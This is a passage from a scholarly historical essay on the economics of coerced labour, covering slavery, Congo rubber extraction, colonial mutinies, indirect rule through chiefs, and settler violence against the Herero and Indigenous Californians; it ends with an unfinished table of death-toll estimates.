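In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, the economist Fenoaltea (1984) argued that slave owners used pain and close supervision for work that mainly took effort, such as digging, and ordinary rewards for work that mainly took care, such as pruning vines. Pain was much less useful for careful work because fear and anger help with heavy labour but harm precision. As an extreme case, he cited a claim that no more than 20 to 25 percent of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles, though historians have since disputed that figure.

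Even within a single industry, coercion tended to be lighter where the work required skill or care. In the silver mines of Potosí, in the Andes, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. In the Colombian Chocó, enslaved miners washed gravel for gold, which required care, and owners freed an unusually large number of them. Ironworks in Maryland and Virginia seem to have preferred payments to whipping, while mines did not.

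Careful work also matters where a worker can do expensive damage. Fenoaltea calculated that an enslaved person in the US South in 1860 worked with about $600 of land, buildings, animals and tools. A malicious worker could have ruined only about $200 of this, one-eighth of the price of a prime field hand. On a Roman vineyard, planting and improving the land that one man tended cost about five times his price. Part of that money went on digging, which nobody could easily undo, but a careless or angry worker could still destroy a great deal.

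Columella, who wrote about Roman agriculture in the first century, disapproved of chain gangs and wanted an overseer who could manage men without cruelty. He even recommended keeping slaves in the infirmary if they were only pretending to be ill. Fenoaltea suggests that an established vineyard might do better to hire outside gangs for heavy digging, because an owner who drove his own slaves with pain would lose their future goodwill. The owner needed them to believe he would treat them tolerably if they worked well, which was a belief about their own interests and did not require them to think slavery just.

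The law-and-economics scholar Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci put more weight on information in *Slavery and Information* (2013). When a master could not observe how well a slave was working, threats were a poor incentive and he had to offer rewards, the greatest of which was freedom. A slave who ran a shop or traded in another town could cheat his master in ways that a slave in a field gang could not.

Manumission, the freeing of slaves by their owners, was much more common in Rome than in the US South. Fenoaltea cites an estimate of 16,000 a year between 81 and 49 BC, when Italy may have had 3 to 4 million slaves. That is a rate of 0.4 to 0.5 percent a year, compared with about 0.06 percent in America in the 1850s. The Roman figure depends on one historian's interpretation of tax revenues. The gap also probably reflects more than the kind of work slaves did, because the two societies differed in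 many other ways. Southern whites, for instance, did not want a large free Black population.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer another explanation for why slaves seldom did careful work. A worker who becomes more productive for her owner gives him a reason to coerce her more, so she avoids learning skills that are useful only to him, or hides that she has them. This could happen even if fear did not make trained craftsmen work badly, as Fenoaltea argues it does. Both explanations may be true, and the scarcity of slaves in such work does not show which matters more.

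Nobody watched the gatherers in the rubber districts, yet the companies gave them almost nothing, which is awkward for a theory based on information. The companies could weigh what each man brought back, so they did not need to see him at work, and hostages made it easy to punish him. But they could not tell from the weight how he had treated the vine. A man whose wife was held by the sentries had every reason to take all the rubber he could and no reason to keep the vine alive for next year. This may be one reason why wild rubber ran out so quickly, and it fits Fenoaltea's theory, since terror made the gatherers work hard without making them take care of the vines.

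### Buying people or letting families grow

Rulers and owners had to replace workers who died or fled, and this replacement cost gave them a reason to keep people alive, which was stronger when the cost was higher. Suppose driving a worker harder would yield an extra £3 of work a year but raise his chance of dying in any year by four percentage points. If a new worker costs £50, the added risk costs the owner £2 a year and he drives the man harder, but if a new worker costs £100, it costs him £4 a year and he holds back.

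A Caribbean planter could replace the dead by buying captives or by letting enslaved families grow. A child had to eat for years before she could do much work. Suppose that upkeep came to £4 a year for twelve years, somewhat less than the £6 or so that Burnard and colleagues estimate for an enslaved person in Jamaica, and that the planter could have earned 8 percent on his money elsewhere. By the time the child was twelve, she would have cost him

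4 × (1.08¹² − 1)/0.08 ≈ £76.

Pregnancy and nursing also took the mother away from the fields. If each birth cost £8 in lost work and half of all infants died, the planter would lose £16 for every child who survived, or about £40 after twelve years' interest, bringing the total to £116. If he could buy an adult captive for £50 and a quarter of new captives died soon after they arrived, each survivor would cost him £67. Buying captives would be cheaper, so a planter who thought this way had little reason to spare pregnant women or feed children well.

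These invented figures show how a steady supply of captives could make it profitable to work people to death. They also show why a planter who borrowed at a high interest rate, or expected to sell up and go home within a few years, would put little value on a small child's future labour.

After Britain ended its slave trade in 1807, Jamaican planters could replace workers only with children born on the island or people they bought from one another. Owners and legislators had seen the change coming and begun to encourage births. Jamaican law exempted women with six living children from hard labour, and many estates paid mothers and midwives small sums when infants survived.

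These measures did not stop the decline. Jamaica's enslaved population fell from about 350,000 in 1807 to about 310,000 in 1834, partly because the last captives were growing old and no young adults were arriving to replace them. Planters also had a reason to drive fit workers harder, since they had fewer of them to produce their sugar. In Barbados, where most enslaved people were already island-born long before the ban, the enslaved population grew. Both islands lost the slave trade in the same year, so the higher cost of replacing enslaved people did not by itself keep them alive.

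The effect of the import ban is also hard to separate from that of the campaign behind it. After 1807 the British government required owners to register the people they enslaved, and later pressed colonial assemblies to restrict whipping. Planters who improved conditions may have been protecting their investment or trying to keep Parliament from abolishing slavery. Evidence from the American South also weakens an explanation based only on the ban. In 1774, more than thirty years before Congress stopped imports, enslaved people there already received a much larger share of the value of their work than enslaved people in Jamaica did, according to Burnard and colleagues.

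The ban gave owners a direct financial interest in women's childbearing but not in keeping families together, since an owner could profit again by selling the child. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show why being sold was likely to leave a slave worse off even apart from the separation. The buyers who can pay most for a slave are usually those who can get the most valuable output from her, and they also gain most from coercion. In the worked example, coercion would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 for a worker sold by the producer in the second row to the one in the first. A high price might therefore help keep a slave alive and also send her to a harsher owner.

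The cost of replacing a worker protects her only if the person who decides how to treat her bears it. A planter who killed a slave destroyed his own property, but a rubber company's agent in the Congo did not own the gatherers and earned more by collecting more rubber. He lost little when a man died or a whole village fled, unless the harvest fell while he was still at the post. Thistlewood was in a similar position as overseer, not owner, of the Egypt plantation. Dependence on labour restrained the Free State less than it restrained slaveholders, partly because those who did the killing did not bear the long-term loss.

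### Slow work, sabotage and flight

Enslaved people could also use their owners' need for work against them. The everyday resistance that Scott described cost owners money, but it was leverage only if it got enslaved people better terms or at least less work. Owners could respond with more force instead.

Working slowly was the safest form of resistance. An owner who has only seen a woman pick 80 pounds of cotton a day cannot be sure that she could pick 120. If she picks 120 once, he may demand it every day, so she has a reason never to show him her best. But an owner of fifty pickers can compare them, and one fast picker can reveal that the others are holding back, so slow work is much safer if nearly everyone does it. The workers on Barrow's plantation apparently managed to withhold some effort, since poor work continued there despite the pain of the whippings.

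On many rice plantations in South Carolina and Georgia, owners set each enslaved worker a daily task and let those who finished early use the rest of the day for themselves. The task gave workers a limit they could point to when an overseer asked for more, and they defended its size as a customary right. The arrangement also saved owners some supervision, so it was not simply a concession to resistance.

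In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion gives workers a reason to sabotage the producer's assets, because they suffer more when they are more productive. If the worker in the first row could secretly reduce the value of a success from 5.81 to 2.19 before the producer chose his guns, her welfare would rise from −0.8 to −0.5. This result depends on the producer not finding out and on there being only one worker. On a plantation with a hundred workers, a man who broke the mill might lighten everyone's work for a week, but only he would be punished, so each worker would prefer that someone else do it.

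The people at Inongo who cut down rubber vines were destroying what made their labour valuable to the state. In the model's terms, they were lowering *V* towards the point where nobody would force them to work. Commissioner Jacques's threat to exterminate them shows that this could hurt the state and that it was dangerous to try. The exhaustion of the vines eventually did more than any threat or petition to make ABIR and Anversoise leave, though most of that exhaustion came from forced gathering rather than sabotage.

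Flight was the most effective form of leverage where people had somewhere to go. In 1756, the Egypt estate lost roughly as much work to runaways and the search for them as two and a half people would do in a 300-day working year. Thistlewood did not treat people better in response, but runaways at least got some days free of work.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider a worker who decides whether to run away after seeing whether her work has succeeded. A producer cannot threaten her with more pain for failure than she would suffer by running away, because she would then run. In the first row, the punishment for failure is 3.19. If the producer could inflict only 0.4 on someone who ran at that point, he could not credibly threaten more than 0.4 for failure and would have to rely more on rewards. Family ties could also make running away more painful, whatever the producer did to those he caught.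 Owners who let families grow may therefore have gained leverage as well as children, since a woman with a husband and a baby had more to lose by leaving.

In sixteenth-century Muscovy, some people were held in a form of bondage that whole families could easily escape. Fenoaltea observes that their masters treated them very mildly and could not break up their marriages. We would expect this if the threat of flight gave them leverage. But most had entered bondage by contract, and they were of the same people as their masters and had extensive legal protection. The law may explain the mild treatment just as well as the ease of escape does.

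Groups that escaped could also bargain with a colony, though the terms did not always help those still enslaved. The treaties that left Jamaica's Maroons free also required them to return later runaways, so the colony used one group of fugitives to stop others from escaping.

An open strike could threaten a whole harvest, but it also gave the authorities an obvious target. When Samuel Sharpe's followers demanded wages, the authorities sent soldiers against them. Workers who acted separately were harder to punish but could win only small things, such as a slower pace or a few days in the woods, because planters needed labour in general but seldom any particular field worker.

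### Whom the need for labour protected

Owners' dependence on coerced labour gave the labourers only weak protection. It mainly protected people who were expensive to replace or whose work required care that owners could not force by beating them. A Roman vine-dresser or an ironworker in Virginia could expect rewards that a cane cutter in Jamaica could not. Because the cane cutter's death would cost his owner money, even he had some protection against murder, but he had very little against hunger, exhaustion or whipping. Where the price of enslaved people was low, owners could profit from treatment that killed them within a few years.

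Masters' dependence on labour gave still less protection to slaves who could not work, even if they had worked for years. Some Roman masters abandoned slaves who fell ill, and anyone who found them could claim them until the emperor Claudius ruled that they should go free. Fenoaltea points out that there is no reason to own people if their work is worth no more than their food. An owner in that position would have no financial reason to force them to work or to feed them.

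## Dependence on soldiers, drivers and chiefs

Jules Jacques could threaten to exterminate the people of Inongo because he had African soldiers who would probably have obeyed him. Only a few Europeans commanded those soldiers, and nobody could force them to obey except other soldiers. Hume described a sultan who had the same problem with his Mamluks, and Weber thought every ruler had it with his staff.

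Enforcers, such as soldiers and patrols, carried out a regime's threats. Intermediaries, such as chiefs and slave drivers, belonged to the subject population and passed on the regime's orders. Some people did both. Soldiers who mutinied took their rifles with them, while a village head who stopped cooperating left the ruler still armed but without anyone who knew which families owed what.

### The Force Publique mutinies

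The Free State's army grew from about 1,500 recruits in 1889 to 17,000 in 1904. Most had not volunteered. Maludi (2023) describes in *La Force publique et les indigènes* how officers seized young men in raids or threatened their families. Recruiters also offered wages, rations and travel, and told men they could serve their country and become heroes. The state thus tried harder to persuade soldiers than to persuade rubber gatherers, though few soldiers received the family allowance it had promised. Many deserted, and officers flogged, tortured or mutilated those they caught.

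The first big mutiny began among men who had served Ngongo Lutete, a warlord who collected ivory and slaves for the Swahili-speaking traders of the eastern Congo. After several defeats he joined the Free State and helped it conquer his former allies. In September 1893 a lieutenant had him shot for treason on thin evidence. The state feared that his guard of 600 men would rebel, so it moved them to Luluabourg, in the Kasai, and took them into the army. Many were Tetela, a people whom European officers particularly valued as soldiers. One officer recalled that he took Tetela men to difficult negotiations because he was certain they would die at his side.

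At roll call on 4 July 1895, soldiers at Luluabourg opened fire on their commander, Captain Pelzer, and the two Europeans with him. They caught Pelzer as he fled, killed him and whipped his corpse. *Les guerres contre Bula Matari (1886-1914)* (2022), a chapter of a social history of the army, lists the usual explanations: revenge for Ngongo Lutete, late pay, Pelzer's brutality and the loss of plunder. In their previous service, the men could take slaves and ivory for themselves, but the state kept the ivory. Maludi adds that the mutiny followed the flogging of one of the soldiers' representatives.

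None of these explanations implies that the soldiers ever thought Leopold had a right to rule them. Pay and fear had kept them obedient, and by 1895 the pay was disappointing. Fear had worked while each man expected the others to obey. That morning, eight soldiers about to leave for another post had 100 cartridges each. Once several men fired together, three Europeans could do little to punish them.

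The state needed two months to organise a pursuit. Some Luba groups joined the mutineers even though the Luba and Tetela were old enemies, and many Tetela villages stayed loyal to the state and fed the officers hunting the rebels. Shared ethnicity therefore did not reliably predict which side people took. The army defeated the main rebel force after about three months, but other bands held out until 1907 or 1908, partly with ammunition from Portuguese territory.

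In February 1897 the vanguard of an expedition to the Nile also mutinied. The expedition's commander, Baron Dhanis, had 3,000 soldiers, who called him *Fimbo Mingi*, "many lashes". His column never crossed the frontier. A short mutiny in 1900 was alarming because it happened at the fort guarding Boma, the capital. The Free State survived all three mutinies, though Roes writes that mutinies and armed resistance kept sizeable regions out of its control.

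The authorities responded mainly by making it harder for soldiers to act together. In November 1894 they had already ordered officers not to post trained men where they could easily get home. From 1908 the army had 21 companies, each with 150 soldiers, eight Congolese non-commissioned officers and four Belgian officers. No more than a quarter of a company could come from one ethnic group.

Suppose a mutiny among 150 men needs 75 to succeed. A quarter of the men is 37, and even if those 37 trust one another completely, they have to approach at least 38 others, who may speak a different language at home and may report them. Like Hume's usurper, the army relied on its men's doubts about one another, and it did not need to convince any of them that Belgium had a right to rule.

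The arrangement worked for about fifty years. On 5 July 1960, days after independence, the newspaper *La Libre Belgique* praised the Force Publique as the only solid institution in the Congo. The same day, soldiers mutinied in Léopoldville and Thysville. Every officer was still European, and the Belgian commander had just told his men that nothing about their mission had changed. Ethnic quotas did little to prevent a mutiny over a grievance that soldiers from every group shared.

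### Slave patrols and poorer whites

The US South gave much of its policing to ordinary white men. Its patrols checked enslaved people's passes, searched their cabins and broke up their meetings. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Slave Patrols Didn’t Just Oppress Enslaved People* (2026), the colonies modelled them on Barbados's 1661 slave code. North Carolina was slower to act than its neighbours, and in 1753 it told county courts to appoint three property owners in each district, where necessary, to search slave quarters for weapons at least four times a year.

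Most patrollers probably had something to gain from slavery. The historian Sally Hadden found from eighteenth-century tax records that patrollers in two Virginia counties were neither wealthy nor landless, according to *Investigating Patrollers*, a review of her book in Commonplace. This began to change after the 1820s, but AAIHS's *Private, Public, and Vigilante Violence in Slave Societies, Part 3* still describes patrollers in the Deep South as generally owning slaves and land.

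Even so, self-interest was not enough to make men patrol. If a year of patrols saved a district of 100 households $500, each household would gain $5 whether or not its own man rode, so every man would prefer to leave the work to his neighbours. NCpedia's *Slave Patrols* describes how North Carolina used fines, small payments and exemptions from other public duties. When there was no sign of revolt, patrollers sometimes neglected their work or treated it as a social occasion. South Carolina let constables force free white men to serve.

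Whites who owned neither land nor slaves had less reason to take part in the slave system. In *A Second Degree of Slavery* (2014), the historian Keri Leigh Merritt estimates that they made up 30 to 50 percent of white southerners before the Civil War. Her *Poor Whites and the Labor Crisis in the Slave South* (2017) puts the share in the cotton belt at about one-third. The journalist W. J. Cash and the historian George Fredrickson argued that racial solidarity kept these whites loyal to the slave system, because slavery gave even the poorest white man someone to look down on. Merritt replies that many of them knew slavery also left them without work or decent wages.

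Slaveholders evidently did not trust racial solidarity alone to keep other whites loyal. When Hinton Helper, a white North Carolinian, argued in an 1857 book that slavery impoverished whites who owned no slaves, slaveholders banned the book and burned him in effigy. From 1830, North Carolina's patrols could arrest anyone, white or Black, caught trading with a slave. In Hamburg, South Carolina, a militia group whipped an Irish bricklayer for "seditious" talk among slaves, shaved half his head and drove him out of the state.

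These cases show what slaveholders feared, but not how many poor whites opposed slavery. Cash could say that the people punished were exceptions. Still, both his explanation and Merritt's imply that slaveholders had to manage what other whites believed. A landless labourer who thought slavery was ruining him might shelter a runaway, or at least refuse to chase one.

Slaveholders never faced a general mutiny of their patrols. The Civil War weakened the patrols by taking men away, and the Union army finally gave enslaved people somewhere to escape to. But Merritt also finds that many poor whites objected to the Confederate cause, and that slaveholders used threats of prison and violence to make them fight.

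### Divisions among free people in Saint-Domingue

Saint-Domingue's free population was already fighting over political rights before the enslaved revolted. Nearly half of the colony's free people were people of colour, and some of them owned plantations and slaves. Free men of colour served in the militia and made up much of the *maréchaussée*, the mounted police who hunted runaways. They had good reason to defend slavery but no reason to defend the laws that barred them from many professions and public offices.

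In October 1790 Vincent Ogé, a wealthy merchant of colour, led a few hundred men in a revolt for equal political rights. He did not call for the end of slavery. The authorities broke him on the wheel the following February. In May 1791 the National Assembly in Paris granted political rights to free men of colour whose parents had both been free, but white colonists refused to comply. White planters, poorer whites and royal officials also disagreed with one another about who should govern the colony and whether it should trade freely.

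Enslaved people on the northern plain revolted in August 1791. At about the same time, free men of colour in the west took up arms against the whites and enlisted some enslaved men. Many of the men who had policed slavery were now at war with the white authorities. They had come to believe that whites had no right to exclude them, though most still thought they were entitled to own slaves.

France granted free men of colour full political equality in April 1792, largely to win back their support. By the summer of 1793 it was also at war with Britain and Spain, and its commissioners in Saint-Domingue were fighting white opponents. The commissioners offered freedom to enslaved men who would join them, and then abolished slavery in the colony altogether.

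The division among free people probably explains the revolt's success better than its outbreak. The enslaved had their own reasons to rebel, and their leaders in the north did not need free allies to begin. In Jamaica in 1760, by contrast, the whites stayed united, had the Maroons' help, and defeated a large revolt.

### The Indian Rebellion of 1857

In 1857 the East India Company, a British trading company, ruled much of India with an army that had roughly five Indian soldiers for every European one. The Company offered regular pay and a pension. Its Bengal Army recruited many high-caste Hindus, who considered soldiering honourable work and expected the Company to respect their religion. Many soldiers also thought that a man owed loyalty to the employer whose salt he had eaten. This was closer to belief in legitimacy than anything Leopold's army had inspired, but the employer also had obligations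 to the soldier.

Several changes made soldiers doubt that the Company was keeping its side of the bargain. In 1856 it annexed Awadh, the kingdom many of them came from. It had also stopped extra pay for service in conquered provinces, and it began requiring new recruits to serve overseas, which some Hindus believed would make them lose their caste.

Early in 1857 a rumour spread that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat. Soldiers had to bite cartridges open, so the fat would have defiled both Hindus and Muslims. Many concluded that the Company meant to break their caste and make them Christians. Officers said the men could use their own grease, but some took the offer as proof that the rumour was true.

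At Meerut, 85 cavalrymen refused cartridges in April 1857. A court martial sentenced most of them to ten years' hard labour, and on 9 May their officers had them put in irons in front of the whole garrison. The ceremony was supposed to frighten the other soldiers, but public punishment is much riskier when the people watching are armed. The next day those soldiers freed the prisoners, killed Europeans and set off for Delhi.

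The Company lost Delhi until September and parts of northern India for longer. Most of the Bengal Army's regiments mutinied or were disarmed, while the armies of Madras and Bombay stayed almost entirely loyal. Soldiers from the recently conquered Punjab helped to retake Delhi. Historians disagree about how important the cartridges were, since the cartridges cannot explain why peasants and landlords joined in. But the rumour about them offended both Hindus and Muslims, so each soldier could expect men of the other religion to share his anger. The rumour of freedom in Jamaica in 1831 had a similar effect.

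Britain then took over from the Company and raised the proportion of Europeans in the Bengal garrison to about one for every two Indians. In 1858 Queen Victoria also issued a proclamation disclaiming any right or wish to impose Christianity on her Indian subjects. Although the British had plenty of force by then, they still thought it worth correcting what Indians believed about their intentions.

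### Slave drivers

A driver was an enslaved man who led a gang in the fields and usually carried a whip. Owners gave drivers better food, clothing and housing, and could flog them or send them back to ordinary field work. Self-interest and fear are enough to explain why most drivers obeyed, whatever they thought of slavery.

Drivers also needed some standing among the people they drove. A gang that hated its driver could make him look incompetent by working slowly. But a driver who protected the gang too openly could lose his position. Genovese called drivers "men between". Some hid other people's mistakes from the overseer, while others were as brutal as the overseer himself.

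Many of the people who met to plan the 1791 revolt in Saint-Domingue were drivers, and one of its first leaders, Boukman, had probably been one. Drivers already gave orders to large groups and could often travel to other estates without attracting suspicion. Owners had given them this authority and freedom of movement to get sugar made, and could not easily take either away without running the gangs themselves.

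### Headmen in Java and the Andes

Under the Cultivation System, which the Dutch introduced in Java in 1830, villagers had to grow sugar, coffee, indigo and other export crops for the government at prices it set. In theory these crops took up a fifth of a village's land. Village heads decided whose fields to use and who would work them. The village heads were under the regents, Javanese aristocrats whom the Dutch employed as district rulers.

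The Dutch had just fought a five-year war against Prince Diponegoro, whom many Javanese nobles and religious leaders had supported. Governor-General Johannes van den Bosch wanted the aristocracy on his side. He strengthened the regents' claim to pass their offices to their sons, and the government paid regents, village heads and Dutch officials a percentage of the crops they delivered. The percentage gave them a reason to demand more, much as bonuses did for rubber agents in the Congo. Villagers in some districts had too little time or land left for rice. Famine struck parts of central Java in the late 1840s.

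The Dutch needed the regents, so they were slow to discipline them. In his novel *Max Havelaar* (1860), the former official Eduard Douwes Dekker accused a regent of robbing villagers and accused his own former superiors of tolerating it. Douwes Dekker had lost his career over such an accusation, so he was not a neutral source. But his story fits the incentives of Dutch officials, who risked disrupting the harvest and provoking unrest if they removed a popular regent.

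In the Andes, Spain gave headmen less money and threatened them more. From 1573 the *mita*, a forced labour system, required highland communities to send about a seventh of their adult men, some 13,000, to the silver mines of Potosí each year. Their hereditary lords, the *kurakas*, had to deliver these workers. Kurakas were exempt from the labour and kept their rank, but officials could jail them or seize their property if they sent too few men.

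Men could escape the mita by leaving their home communities, and many did. If a kuraka owed 70 men and 20 had left, he had to find substitutes or pay for them. The people who remained expected him to protect them and share his wealth in return for their work, and every extra man he sent to Potosí made it harder to keep their respect.

In 1780 José Gabriel Condorcanqui, a kuraka who had asked in vain for his communities to be released from the mita, began the largest revolt in Spanish America up to that time. He took the name Túpac Amaru II, after the last Inca ruler, and hanged the local Spanish governor, claiming to act on the king's orders. Other kurakas fought for Spain and helped defeat him. A kuraka could raise an army with the same authority he used to send men to the mines, so Spain depended on most kurakas choosing not to raise one against it.

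### Chiefs under British indirect rule

In much of Africa, Britain governed through existing rulers, a policy known as indirect rule. The historian Anthony Kirk-Greene counted 386 British administrators in Nigeria in the 1930s, when its population was about 20 million. The ratio is

20,000,000 ÷ 386 ≈ 52,000 people for each administrator.

This figure leaves out soldiers, police and technical staff, so it understates Britain's strength, but it still means that most Nigerians rarely dealt with a British official. In the north, Muslim emirs collected taxes and ran courts. The British paid them salaries and protected them from rivals, but could depose an emir who defied them.

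In southeastern Nigeria, many Igbo communities had no chiefs, so the British appointed some. People called them "warrant chiefs", after the certificates that gave them their powers. In late 1929 a rumour spread that the government was about to tax women. Tens of thousands of women surrounded warrant chiefs' houses, demanded their resignations and attacked the courts where the chiefs sat. Police and soldiers killed about fifty women. The government then replaced many warrant chiefs with councils that it hoped would be closer to local custom.

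The contrast with the north suggests that it mattered whether people accepted a chief's authority, though there were other differences. Taxation was new in the southeast, and the price of palm oil, which many women sold, had fallen. The warrant chiefs had still lasted about thirty years, so a regime could use chiefs with little legitimacy for decades.

Mahmood Mamdani, a Ugandan political scientist, argued in *Citizen and Subject* (1996) that chiefs' power came mainly from the colonial state. Europeans in the towns were citizens with rights under civil law, while rural Africans were subjects under "customary" law, and the chief made the rules, judged cases, collected taxes and punished offenders. Mamdani called this "decentralized despotism". Colonial officials picked out the most authoritarian parts of local custom, or invented some, and enforced them. Many earlier chiefs had needed the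 support of elders and followers, who could restrain them or leave, but a chief backed by colonial police could ignore both groups.

The historian Thomas Spear replied to this kind of argument in a 2003 article on the limits of invented tradition. He wrote that officials could not make up customs at will, because people remembered older ones and argued about them. A chief who ignored his obligations lost his followers' respect and was then of little use to the British. The events of 1929 support Spear, but Mamdani could point out that the warrant chiefs had ruled for decades by then. The two views are compatible if custom made a chief easier to keep in power, and the British relied more on force where custom was weak.

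### Is borrowed legitimacy still legitimacy?

A farmer in northern Nigeria might have paid his tax because he thought the emir had a right to it, and had no opinion of the British king. In that case, Britain ruled him without his believing in its legitimacy, but it still depended on his believing in the emir's. If he paid only because the emir's police would otherwise take his goats, Britain was relying on fear, and the emir's title had no effect on whether he paid.

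Until the chief lost his standing, an outsider could rarely tell one farmer from another. In the earlier example of 200 subjects, guilt about disobeying cut the number of people a ruler had to be able to punish from 20 to 4. A respected chief might inspire that guilt on a foreign ruler's behalf. If he lost respect by collecting the ruler's taxes, the ruler would again have to be able to punish 20 people, and with one administrator for every 52,000 people he might not be able to.

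A colonial government that borrowed legitimacy from chiefs still depended on legitimacy, though it can look as if it ruled without any. This borrowing could also explain why some colonial governments spent little on persuasion. They may have needed their subjects to believe in a right to rule, and found that their subjects already believed chiefs had one. If so, these governments are weaker precedents for a ruler who needs no such belief.

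The explanation works less well for the Free State's rubber districts, where the companies and their sentries undermined the leaders villagers respected. It hardly applies to Caribbean plantations. A driver might have his gang's respect, but planters bought captives from many African societies, and the rulers those captives had once obeyed were in Africa.

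## Colonial rule over people whose labour was not wanted

Planters, rubber companies and the colonial governments that taxed through chiefs depended on other people's labour, but many settlers in North America, Australia and southern Africa mainly wanted land where other people already lived. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model does not cover this case, because a settler who had no use for people's labour might still want them gone from the river where he meant to water his sheep.

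### Wolfe on land and labour

In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued that colonists who wanted land tended to get rid of its inhabitants, while colonists who wanted labour had a reason to keep people alive. Enslaved women's children added to their owners' wealth, whereas Indigenous women's children added to the population living on land that settlers wanted. Wolfe thought this difference explained why white Americans classified the two groups in opposite ways. Any African ancestor made a person Black, but white ancestors made a person less Indian, so mixed marriages reduced the number of people with a recognised claim to land.

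Wolfe called this tendency the "logic of elimination". Its purpose is to end a native society's hold on its territory, and killing is only one way to do that. Settlers and their governments also expelled and converted native people, took their children and divided their common land into private plots. He therefore thought settler colonialism always tended to eliminate native societies but did not always lead to genocide.

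Wolfe's best example is the Cherokee of Georgia. By the 1830s many were successful farmers, some owned slaves, and the nation had a written constitution much like that of the United States. A government that wanted productive subjects would have had little reason to remove them. According to Wolfe, Georgia's officials objected to the farms and the constitution because they showed that the Cherokee meant to stay. Troops rounded up the Cherokee in 1838 and sent them west of the Mississippi. The cotton planters who moved onto land in the region needed labour, but they got it from the enslaved people they brought with them.

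For the other half of the argument, Wolfe relied on Colin Tatz, a scholar of genocide. Tatz held that apartheid South Africa did not commit genocide because it depended on African workers. Wolfe agreed, and said the same of American slavery. He thought lynching and segregation followed emancipation partly because it had made Black Americans partly dispensable. That explanation is less convincing, since southern landowners still wanted Black workers, and terror helped keep their wages low and stop them from voting.

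South Africa also shows that colonists could want both land and labour. The Natives Land Act of 1913 left Africans only about 7 percent of the country, while mines and white farms still employed them in large numbers. The historian Robin Kelley made this objection to Wolfe in a 2017 essay, arguing that settlers there wanted the land and the labour but did not want stable African communities.

### German South West Africa

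Germany claimed what is now Namibia in 1884. In *Colonization, Genocide and Resurgence*, the historian Jan-Bart Gewald describes how Theodor Leutwein, later the colony's governor, won influence over the Herero, a cattle-keeping people. In 1894 Leutwein used cannon and cavalry to restore an ousted chief, Samuel Maharero, as paramount chief of all the Herero, a position German officials had helped invent. In return, Maharero gave him land, cattle and workers. A cattle plague then killed at least two-thirds of Hereroland's cattle within six months. Many Herero had to work for wages and their chiefs sold more land, so at this stage the Germans were getting both labour and land.

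Settlers wanted land to stay cheap. Herero chiefs sold it to them for between half a mark and one mark a hectare, while land companies charged one to five marks. When Leutwein and the missionaries tried to set aside reserves that chiefs could not sell, settlers and many of Leutwein's officers objected. Lieutenant Zürn, who had to draw the boundaries, forged several chiefs' signature marks on one of the treaties. War broke out in January 1904. Gewald blames settler paranoia and Zürn's panic, while other historians have put more weight on what the Herero had already lost.

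Some Germans called for the destruction of the Herero. Leutwein replied that 60,000 or 70,000 people would be hard to annihilate and that the colony needed them as cattle breeders and "especially as laborers". He wrote that it would be enough if they were "politically dead". He wanted to negotiate, but Berlin forbade it and gave the command to General Lothar von Trotha.

Trotha defeated the Herero at the Waterberg in August 1904, drove them into the Omaheke desert and posted troops along the waterholes. On 2 October he ordered them to leave the country (English translation in German History in Documents and Images, *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order*). He said his soldiers would shoot any who stayed within the German border, armed or not, and would drive women and children away or fire at them. In a note to his troops, he told them to aim over the heads of women and children, and predicted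 that the troops would take no more male prisoners.

The next morning the Germans hanged several prisoners in front of about 30 others. They read the order to the survivors in their own language, gave them printed copies and drove them into the desert. Trotha evidently wanted other Herero to hear the threat, so expelling people by terror also depended on their believing it. But a man who gathered rubber in the Congo could at least hope that obeying would save him, whereas the Herero had to obey by crossing a desert whose water the army held. *The Herero genocide* (Gewald, 2003) quotes, in German, a statement in which Trotha described his policy as terrorism and cruelty and said that he destroyed African tribes with "streams of blood".

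Kaiser Wilhelm II withdrew the order after an outcry in Germany. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow had given him several reasons to do so, including Germany's reputation and the colony's need for African workers. Gewald reports in a study of forced labour that Bülow also recommended having missionaries persuade the Herero to surrender and having the army put them in guarded camps and make them work.

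Leutwein's economic argument had partly prevailed, but it gave the prisoners little protection. Erichsen (2005), in *The angel of death has descended violently among them*, found that the camps forced people to do hard, unpaid work regardless of age, sex or health, and that in some cases up to 70 percent of the prisoners died. Prisoners accounted for about a third of all wartime deaths among the Herero and the Nama, a southern people who had also gone to war. Officers had not paid for the prisoners, so they did not have to pay to replace those they worked to death. The state also took the land and livestock of both peoples. When it closed the camps in 1908, it replaced them with pass and labour laws.

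Estimates of Herero deaths run as high as about 80 percent of the population. A 1911 census counted 15,130 Herero in the colony, which is 75 to 78 percent below Leutwein's prewar figure. But the sociologist Haeussler cites estimates that between 1,000 and 9,000 Herero escaped to British territory. If 9,000 escaped, the share who died falls to between 60 and 66 percent. The death rate could have reached 80 percent only if the prewar population was larger than Leutwein's figure, which is possible because German officials had no reliable count before the war.

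### California

The United States conquered California from Mexico in 1846, and the gold rush began two years later. Mexican ranchers had relied on Indigenous workers. The new settlers wanted gold, farmland and pasture, and by 1860 the state had about 380,000 people, so employers could usually hire someone else. Legends of America's *Diminishing the Indians in California*, a popular account, describes how Indigenous people lost jobs, especially skilled ones, to white workers and had less wild food as farming became more intensive.

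The state helped settlers kill Indigenous people and make them work. Historian Benjamin Madley, quoted in Blakemore's History.com article, argues that the state encouraged vigilantes by rewarding militiamen who killed Indians. He counts at least 6,460 people killed by vigilantes between 1846 and 1873, and at least 1,600 by the US Army.

PBS's *Act for the Government and Protection of Indians* describes how an 1850 law supplied forced workers. Any white person could accuse an unemployed Indian of vagrancy before a justice of the peace, who could then hire him out to the highest bidder. The law also allowed settlers to put orphans to work. Settlers took 10,000 to 27,000 people as forced labourers, including 4,000 to 7,000 children, according to the online encyclopedia article *California genocide*.

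Forced labour could lead directly to the killing. In 1849, Pomo people near Clear Lake killed two ranchers who had enslaved and starved them. The following year, cavalry and volunteers retaliated, mostly against people who had not been involved. Blakemore estimates that they killed around 400 people, though estimates vary widely.

California's Indigenous population fell by about 120,000 between 1846 and 1870, from 150,000 to 30,000. *California genocide* collects estimates of violent deaths from Madley, the historian Gary Clayton Anderson, the demographer Sherburne Cook and California's Secretary of State. The right-hand column compares these estimates with the fall in population. The comparison is approximate because the estimates cover slightly different years.

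| Estimate | Violent deaths | Share of the fall in population |
|---|---|---|
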